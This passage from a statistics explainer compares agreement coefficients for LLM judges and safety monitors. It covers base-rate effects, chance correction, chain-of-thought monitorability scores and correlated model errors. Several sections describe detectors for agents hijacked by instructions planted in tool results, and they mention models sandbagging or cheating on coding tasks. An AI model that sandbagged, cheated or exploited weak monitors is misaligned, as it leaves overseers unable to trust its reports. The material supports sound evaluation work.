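Gwet made this argument in a dispute over a similar example. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013), which discusses 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in the standard coefficients, describes two doctors who test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but a different one, so they agree on 998 people. Kappa, pi and alpha all come out slightly below zero. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, replied that these values are correct because a test without a single agreed case is "totally unreliable indeed". In *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet (2013) called that reply demagogic. He argued that raters who strongly agree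 must get a high agreement coefficient, and that measuring how well a test detects a rare trait requires a different study and different statistics.

Gwet also considers the reverse case, in which the disease is so common that each doctor finds only one healthy person. The coefficients are again close to zero, and he concludes that the low values have little to do with how reliable the test is. But this case has the same gap in its evidence, since the doctors never agree on who is healthy.

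The claim that detection is a separate question is harder to dismiss, but the doctors do badly on detection too. Gwet recommends measuring it with the odds ratio. Here, that is the odds that the second doctor reports the disease in someone the first called ill, divided by the odds that the second reports it in someone the first called healthy. If the doctors' results were unrelated, the ratio would be about one. It is zero, which supports Krippendorff's verdict, but each doctor reported only one positive result, which is far too little data for a conclusion.

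A second possible answer is that AC1 was never meant for such a judge. Gwet's bias analysis assumes that each rater's sensitivity equals that rater's specificity, whereas the judge that always says "no" has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one. The model may be reasonable for two trained people who read every item and are occasionally unsure. It is a poor fit for an LLM judge, because the comparison is often meant to test whether the judge is responding to the content at all.

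### Whether AC1 measures the same thing as kappa

Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it. With two labels, 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated raters who each flag a fraction π of items would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Expected disagreement falls as labels become more lopsided, so AC1 rises while kappa falls, even if observed agreement stays the same.

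For the raters in their earlier example, who each use one label 90% of the time, AC1 is still 0.76 at the minimum possible agreement of 80%, while kappa is −0.11. On the 1977 verbal scale, 0.76 counts as "substantial" agreement, even though it is the lowest AC1 these raters could get. Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop applying that scale to AC1. They trace the habit to a case study that Gwet co-authored, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013). AC1 has since become popular. Vach and Gerke counted three citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale.

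Krippendorff had raised much the same objection in 2016, and Feng and Zhao answered it. They follow Gwet in holding that pi's chance term represents chance agreement only if all ratings are independent, and nobody believes that real raters' ratings are. People guess when an item is hard, and an estimate of chance agreement should reflect that.

Kappa and AC1 use "chance agreement" to mean different things. Kappa's chance term is a point of comparison, and using it doesn't assume that raters guess all the time. AC1's chance term estimates how much of the observed agreement came from guessing. If two careful raters clear 890 harmless transcripts, those matches don't come from guessing, so Gwet is right to leave most of them in. Kappa takes most of them out because two raters with no ability to spot bad behaviour could have produced the same matches.

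### An experiment with known reliability

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tried to settle the matter with data. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right. They varied three things:

- the number of bars to choose from (two, four, six or eight)
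- the difference between the two longest bars, in eight steps of difficulty
- how unevenly the right answers were distributed (50:50, 75:25 or 99:1)

From 9,950 pairs of judgements they then assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, and calculated seven coefficients for every session.

Zhao and colleagues needed a true reliability value to compare the coefficients with. Given the bar lengths, raters should hesitate only between the two longest bars. Matching guesses should then be wrong as often as right, so the researchers took chance agreement to be twice the share of items on which both raters gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted this from observed agreement to get true reliability, which averaged 0.555.

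| | Squared correlation with true reliability | Average error | Average score at 50:50 | Average score at 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| True reliability | | | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Pi and alpha were almost identical to kappa. Raw agreement, which all the others are supposed to improve on, followed true reliability most closely, while AC1 had the smallest average error. S was accurate on average, but it rose from 0.40 with two bars to 0.64 with eight, even though true reliability barely changed.

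AC1 was accurate in the experiment, but the results give less support to its theory. In 2016 Feng and Zhao wrote that AC1's chance term has a strong positive correlation with difficulty. In the experiment, difficulty explained under 1% of the variation in that term. True chance agreement did depend on difficulty, rising from 0.02 in the easiest sessions to 0.38 in the hardest. Zhao and colleagues attribute AC1's accuracy largely to errors that cancel out, and they want new coefficients that take difficulty into account.

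How much the experiment counts against kappa depends on its definition of true reliability, which assumes that raters guess as if flipping a fair coin. If the same answer is right for 99 items out of 100, and both raters always give that answer without looking, they agree on all 100 items and are wrong together on one. By the study's definition, their chance agreement is then 0.02 and their true reliability is 0.98, even though they behave like the judge that always says "no".

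The raters in the study probably had little opportunity to behave that way. The researchers assembled the sessions afterwards from separate judgements, so a rater whose answer ended up in a 99:1 session would not have known that one answer was nearly always right there. For raters like these, who look at each item and can't exploit the base rate, the experiment is good evidence that kappa is a poor guide to accuracy. It doesn't show which coefficient would expose a judge that has learned the base rate.

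### Kappa as a score for classifiers

Delgado and Tibau criticise another use of kappa, ranking classifiers against known labels. They found cases in which kappa rises as a classifier gets worse. The objection about comparing different populations doesn't apply here, since every classifier is scored on the same items.

In one family of examples, a classifier has one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and a growing number of missed positives. With four misses, kappa is −0.21 and the Matthews correlation is −0.30. With 100 misses, Matthews falls to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.02. The same happens in an example with three classes, where kappa moves from −0.10 to −0.01 and Matthews from −0.39 to −0.49 as the errors increase.

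All of these scores are negative, so the classifiers already do worse than unrelated labels would. With two classes and a kappa above zero, adding misses without changing the other counts always lowers kappa, because its numerator shrinks while its denominator grows. The advice in the paper's title is therefore broader than these examples justify, but they do show that kappa shouldn't be used to rank systems that score below chance.

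When kappa and Matthews are above zero, they still differ if a classifier uses a label more or less often than the humans do. The judge that finds 45 of 50 positives flags 140 items where the humans flagged 50, and scores 0.43 on kappa and 0.50 on Matthews. Kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and Matthews is their geometric mean, so kappa never exceeds Matthews when both are positive. When a classifier makes only one kind of error, the gap is at most about 0.13.

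### Choosing a coefficient for an LLM judge

Papers on LLM judges use different coefficients. The psychosis study and the tests by Norman and colleagues used kappa. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, used AC1 to measure how well four language models agreed with human assessors on whether documents were relevant to search queries. They clustered the query-document pairs by meaning and measured agreement within each cluster. They preferred AC1 because kappa dropped towards zero in clusters where nearly all the human labels were the same, and AC1 didn't.

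The drawback of that choice is that a model that calls every document irrelevant gets an AC1 close to one in clusters where almost every document is irrelevant. Mohtadi and Demartini also treat large differences in AC1 between clusters as a sign of bias, but some of the difference can come from the mix of labels. At 80% agreement, AC1 is 0.60 if both raters split their labels evenly and 0.76 if both use one label nine times in ten. That difference is too small to explain the most extreme contrasts they look for, above 0.8 in one cluster and below 0.2 in another.

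Acceptance thresholds need the same care. With two labels, a PABAK of 0.70 is equivalent to 85% raw agreement. In one of the two collections that Mohtadi and Demartini used, 15% of the documents are relevant, so a judge that calls every document irrelevant would have an AC1 of 0.83 and a PABAK of 0.70, just enough to be accepted at a threshold of 0.70.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when the sample is small. Suppose a human and an LLM judge label 14 transcripts. The human flags one, the judge flags two others, and they agree on the remaining 11. Agreement is 78.6% and kappa is −0.11, which looks very bad. If one of the judge's two flags had been on the transcript the human flagged, kappa would have been 0.63. A sample with so few flags can't show whether the judge is good or bad, and switching to AC1 (0.74 in the first case) only makes the uncertainty harder to see.

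Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, which guards against picking the most flattering number afterwards, and also reporting raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest considering how informative a shared "no" is. When two engineers both leave a box unticked on an aircraft inspection checklist, they have confirmed something useful. But if two people disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, their agreement that it shows no other animal tells us very little, and adding more animals to the form would raise their raw agreement.

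The choice of coefficient then follows from what the team wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the two give the same label? | Raw agreement (PABAK is the same number rescaled) | High for a judge that always gives the common answer |
| If one flags an item, how likely is the other to flag it too? | Positive agreement, with negative agreement for clearances | Chance level changes with the flagging rate |
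| Do the two separate the same cases, given how strict each one is? | Kappa | Low for rare categories, even with fairly accurate raters |
| Can one rater stand in for the other? | Pi, or alpha for many raters or missing ratings | As for kappa |
| How closely do a classifier's labels follow the true ones? | Matthews correlation | Changes with prevalence, and undefined if the classifier uses only one label |
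| How much agreement is left after removing lucky guesses by raters who otherwise know the answer? | AC1 | Depends on guesses being like coin flips |

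## What does a monitor's test score say when the behaviour it looks for is rare?

A monitor that does well on a test set of half bad and half harmless transcripts can still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, so it catches nine in ten bad transcripts and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless ones. On 100,000 transcripts, it would produce these results on average:

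| Prevalence | Bad transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 0.08 |

With p for prevalence, the formula is:

precision = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity))

When bad behaviour is rare, precision depends mostly on specificity. In the last row, raising sensitivity to 1.00 would increase precision only from 0.083 to 0.091, while raising specificity to 0.999 would increase it to 0.47.

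The monitor can still be useful at a precision of 0.08. A reviewer who reads the 1,089 transcripts it flags, instead of all 100,000, will find 90 of the 100 bad ones. But if each flag shuts down an agent or suspends a user's account, about 11 out of 12 of those actions are mistakes.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 only two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before the share of real ones fell that low. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012),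 quote his advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of possible false alarms.

The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an agent's harmless steps, independently of each other, and one flagged step is enough to flag the run. It will then flag about 40% of harmless 50-step runs.

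### Measures that change with prevalence

For the same monitor, common measures behave as follows. Kappa here compares the monitor's flags with the true labels.

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

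Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Neither depends on the proportion of bad transcripts, because sensitivity is calculated only from the bad transcripts and specificity only from the harmless ones. J is also balanced accuracy corrected for chance, since random flagging gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average, and (balanced accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) equals J.

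The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) also does not depend on prevalence. For a monitor that gives each transcript a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing an LLM judge that will compare how often different models misbehave. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The difference between two models' flag rates is J times the difference between their true rates, so a judge with a J of 0.5 halves every difference. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of responses break a rule. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher accuracy and F1, but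 A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

However, J doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. When violations are very rare, judge A flags about 15% of responses by mistake and judge B about 8%. B's flag rate then varies less, enough that B would need slightly fewer responses than A to detect the same difference between two models. J is even less suitable when people have to read the flagged responses. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.90 has the same J as ours, but at 0.1% prevalence its precision is 0.01, while ours is 0.08.

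AUROC has a similar limitation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows this for detectors that read an AI agent's tool calls to detect whether an attacker has taken control of the agent by planting instructions in the text a tool returns. In 11 earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at 2% prevalence its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

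They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that has a language model check after each step whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But under the released rule, which flags a run if any step looks wrong, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version 3.8%. At 2% prevalence, their precision (the share of alerts that are right) would be 0.10 and 0.32, a threefold difference despite almost equal AUROCs.

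### When the kind of case changes

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which kinds of cases the test set contains, though not on the proportion that are bad. Medical researchers call this dependence a spectrum effect. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse among patients who all have similar symptoms.

For example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are meant to be hard to tell from attacks. With only ordinary runs as negatives, J is 0.65 and precision at 2% prevalence is 0.117. These fall to 0.38 and 0.039 with only hard negatives.

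Changing the benchmark can have a larger effect. On AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, the Claude version of AlignmentCheck flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, about eight times its rate on AgentDojo, while its sensitivity hardly changed. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

The accuracy of applying a test set's sensitivity and specificity to real traffic therefore depends on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones. For precision, the harmless cases matter more. A team can measure the false alarm rate on them fairly easily by running the monitor on ordinary traffic and having people check a sample of the flags.

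### Estimating the true rate from flags

Sometimes a team wants to know how common bad behaviour is, not which transcripts contain it. The raw flag rate is a poor answer. At 0.1% prevalence our monitor flags 1.09% of transcripts, about 11 times the true rate. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, works backwards from the error rates:

1. The flag rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity), the share of correct flags plus the share of false alarms.
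2. Solving for p gives p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For our monitor, the estimate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same estimator as (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate). This is the general formula for chance correction, where the false alarm rate is the flag rate expected if nothing is bad and sensitivity is the flag rate expected if everything is bad.

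The correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the team believes our monitor's specificity is 0.99, but it is really 0.985. The monitor flags 1.59% of transcripts, and the formula estimates that 0.66% contain the behaviour, nearly seven times the true rate of 0.1%. If specificity is really 0.995, the estimate is −0.46%. Telling these cases apart takes many labelled transcripts. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% margin of error on a specificity of 0.99 is about 0.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.05 points, half the true rate, would take about 150,000 harmless transcripts.

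Two recent studies have run into this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the estimate is set to zero whenever the classifier matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. With only three errors, the real false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study allows for this by redrawing sensitivity and specificity at random in each of 10,000 resamples. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula can't give a positive estimate for any judge that is better than chance.

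### Intervals for corrected estimates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the correction with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. Let f be the flag rate on n transcripts, and suppose people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ bad transcripts to measure specificity (Sp) and sensitivity (Se). The approximate variance of the estimate is:

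[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Running the judge on more transcripts shrinks only the first term. When p is small, the second term makes up most of the rest, which is why specificity matters so much. Dividing by J² also increases the variance for weak judges. If J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the variance quadruples for the same numerator.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled ones. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

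If people have to label some items anyway, a team could skip the judge and count the bad ones. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested gave a lower variance than this count, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction compares much less well when the behaviour is rare. With our monitor at 0.1% prevalence, it gives about 13 times the variance of a simple count in the same random sample of labelled transcripts, even if the monitor reads an unlimited number of others.

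A team whose reviewers already check every flag can estimate the total number of cases without using specificity. Our monitor's 1,089 flags contain 90 confirmed cases, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimated total of 100. An error in the sensitivity still matters, but it changes the estimate in proportion. If the monitor really catches only 80% of cases, the true number is 112 or 113.

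Corrections can also mislead when a team reuses one judge's measured error rates for several models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers, hardly better than chance, and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model to both, a corrected comparison on these questions confidently favoured the wrong model. On mathematics questions, J was higher and more similar for the two models, and the estimates were more reliable.

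Fiedler found that PPI++ was more stable. This method starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge to reduce noise, but it needs human labels for each model. Lee and colleagues also show that a basic version of the method is biased when the rate of bad cases differs between the labelled set and the test set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

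### Monitors that any real monitor should beat

The simplest null baselines for a monitor don't read the transcripts at all:

| Null monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Accuracy at 0.1% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

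An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set therefore does not show that a monitor can detect the behaviour. The fairest random baseline flags transcripts at the same rate as the real monitor, because it gives reviewers the same amount of work. At 0.1% prevalence, our monitor flags about 1.1% of transcripts and catches 90 of the 100 bad ones, while a random monitor with the same flag rate would catch about one.

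Rules that use only superficial features are harder to beat. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares monitors for customer-service agents that fail without raising an error, using 660 runs, 64 of them successful. The number of steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. On a smaller set of runs, a search for phrases that signal giving up gave 0.594. A monitor based on the agent's internal activations reached 0.787, but this fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed the part of the monitor's output that length could predict.

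An LLM judge did worse than all of these. It called 99% of the runs failures, although about 10% had succeeded. When Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the failure probability the judge assigned, its AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance.

The length rule's AUROC was 0.740 for airline tasks but 0.456 for retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A rule from one domain can therefore be too weak a baseline in another. Whether length counts as real information depends on the purpose. If failing agents do take longer, a length rule helps to find them, but a team gains little from an expensive monitor that does no better than the rule.

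Keyword rules can also expose a flaw in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues found five fixed strings from the attackers' instructions in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that looked for those strings had an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also appeared in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, so the rule detects planted instructions whether or not the agent followed them. A monitor with a near-perfect score on this test may also be detecting only the planted instructions.

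Null baselines don't show whether a monitor can work within a team's review budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that some monitors have no usable threshold. If a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of harmless ones a 10, even the strictest threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of 5%. A team that can review only 2% of its traffic can't use this monitor without discarding some flags at random.

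### How researchers score monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can work out something about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a set of tests for it, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes as three types:

- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to detect a property of the output that researchers can check, such as cheating on a coding task.
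- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solution paths and ask the monitor to find one of them in the reasoning.
- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.

OpenAI's score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, this equals sensitivity × specificity. The score doesn't depend on prevalence, and monitors that flag everything or nothing score zero. But it isn't corrected for chance. A monitor that flags at random with probability r scores r(1 − r), so a coin flip scores 0.25, even though its J is zero.

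Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the calculation:

1. Run the model many times with and without the hint, and record how often it gives the hinted answer. Call these shares p₁ and p₀.
2. Calculate R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused.
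3. Take the share of hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint, divide it by R, and cap the result at one. This replaces sensitivity.
4. Multiply by the geometric mean of two specificities, one from runs without the hint and one from runs where the model saw the hint but gave another answer.

If the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 20% to 80%, R is 0.75. For a monitor that attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint, step 3 gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

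Dividing by R assumes that as many of the monitor's detections as possible fall on answers the hint caused. Fu and colleagues prove that step 3 gives an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects. They also derive a lower bound, which is (detection rate + R − 1) / R, or zero if that is negative. In the example, the true share lies between 0.47 and 0.80.

The generous assumption also raises the score that a random monitor can get. A monitor that flags at random with probability r scores min(1, r/R) × (1 − r). The table gives its highest score across all values of r, first with OpenAI's formula and then with the lower bound in place of step 3.

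| Hinted answer without and with the hint | R | Best random score, OpenAI's formula | Best random score, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 60% and 95% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A score of 0.60 is well above chance in the first row and below what a random monitor can reach in the fourth. Scores for two models are therefore hard to compare if hints affect one model more than the other. Whether monitorability appears to have improved can also depend on which bound is used. In one test, after Fu and colleagues trained a small model to make its reasoning easier to monitor, its score rose by 12 points with the upper bound and fell by 6 with the lower.

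Small effects also make the score more vulnerable to sampling noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run, but by then the prompts had almost stopped causing sandbagging, and the score mostly reflected chance differences. OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to check that an intervention has a clear effect and calculates the score on the rest, so that a lucky result can't both select a question and raise its score. This removes the weakest interventions, but with OpenAI's 30 samples per condition, one that raises the frequency of the hinted answer from 60% to 95% would usually pass, and a random monitor can still score 0.63 on it.

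*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows a benchmark called MonitorBench and uses only step 3, which leaves out specificity, so a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows how much specificity can affect a result. In one of its settings, nudging a model explicitly instead of implicitly raised the monitor's detection rate by 11 points, but g-mean² rose by only 0.01 because the monitor also gave more false alarms. In another setting, nearly every explicit nudge changed the model's answer, which left only 15 negatives for measuring specificity.

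A test set can also have few or no positive cases. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property dataset, so a monitor had nothing to detect. OpenAI reports outcome-property and process results when there are at least three positive cases, but with three cases a measured sensitivity can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

Developers now publish these scores when they release models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models. A team can't work out from such a score what share of its alerts will be real, because monitors with very different sensitivity and specificity can have the same g-mean² of 0.80. At 0.1% prevalence, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.99 has a precision of 7.5%, while one with a sensitivity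 of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81 has a precision of 0.5%.

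## How much agreement between two AI models should be put down to chance?

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree on only 50%. To find out whether two models tend to make the same mistakes, we therefore have to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Shared mistakes matter because developers often use one model to check another, and the checker will approve the mistakes it shares.

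### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It marks every answer as right or wrong and counts how often two systems' marks match. For systems with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is:

chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is then (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). This is Cohen's kappa calculated on the marks, with each system's accuracy replacing a rater's marginals. Two systems that are each 90% accurate have a chance agreement of 0.82, so if their marks match on 91% of items, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.50.

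In one experiment, people and networks classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07 with people, and so did CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. But the two networks scored 0.71 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks and the people very likely used different strategies. They added that similar errors are necessary for two systems to share a strategy but don't prove that they do.

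### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. If the right answer is A and two models choose B and C, error consistency counts a match because both are wrong. It also ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), works as follows:

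1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. For each model, average the probability it gives to the right option. Call these averages m₁ and m₂.
3. Imagine two unrelated models that give m₁ and m₂ to the right option on every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With k options per question, their chance agreement is m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1).
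4. CAPA is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose one model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their agreement on that question is the sum of the products for each option, 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.46. If both models average 0.7 on the right option over a whole test, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52, and an observed agreement of 0.64 gives a CAPA of (0.64 - 0.52) / (1 - 0.52) = 0.25.

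Goel and colleagues rejected ordinary kappa because the letters on a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning. Kappa's chance term depends on how often each model answers A, B, C or D, but a test designer can shuffle the options. If each letter is right equally often, chance agreement under kappa is about 0.25, however accurate the models are. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would then have a kappa of about 0.75, because their shared knowledge of the right answers counts as agreement beyond chance. CAPA includes that knowledge in its chance term.

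Because CAPA uses probabilities, a low score can mean that two models are unsure rather than different. Suppose two identical models give 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question. Their observed agreement is 0.52, the same as chance, so their CAPA is zero. Goel and colleagues also calculated a version that uses only each model's top answer, which doesn't have this problem.

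### Judges, training and capability

Goel and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that also make sense without answer options, and had 39 models answer them with and without the options. They applied CAPA to the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

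The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since a more accurate model deserves a higher score and also tends to be more similar to a capable judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, so similarity accounted for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. Accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions, so part of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in how well the models answer questions when they aren't given options.

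Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how shared errors can bias accuracy estimates. They used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for scoring other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge.

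Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a large "student" model learns from the answers of a smaller "supervisor" and can end up more accurate than the supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while supervisors averaged 79.2%. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

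To see where the gains came from, they also trained each student on correct answers. On test questions that this version got wrong, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42% of the time when the supervisor was right, compared with about 12% when the supervisor was also wrong. The student had therefore learned things from the supervisor that it did not already know.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The version of CAPA based on top answers rose too, so the trend isn't just a result of more capable models being more confident.

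### Later tests of correlated errors

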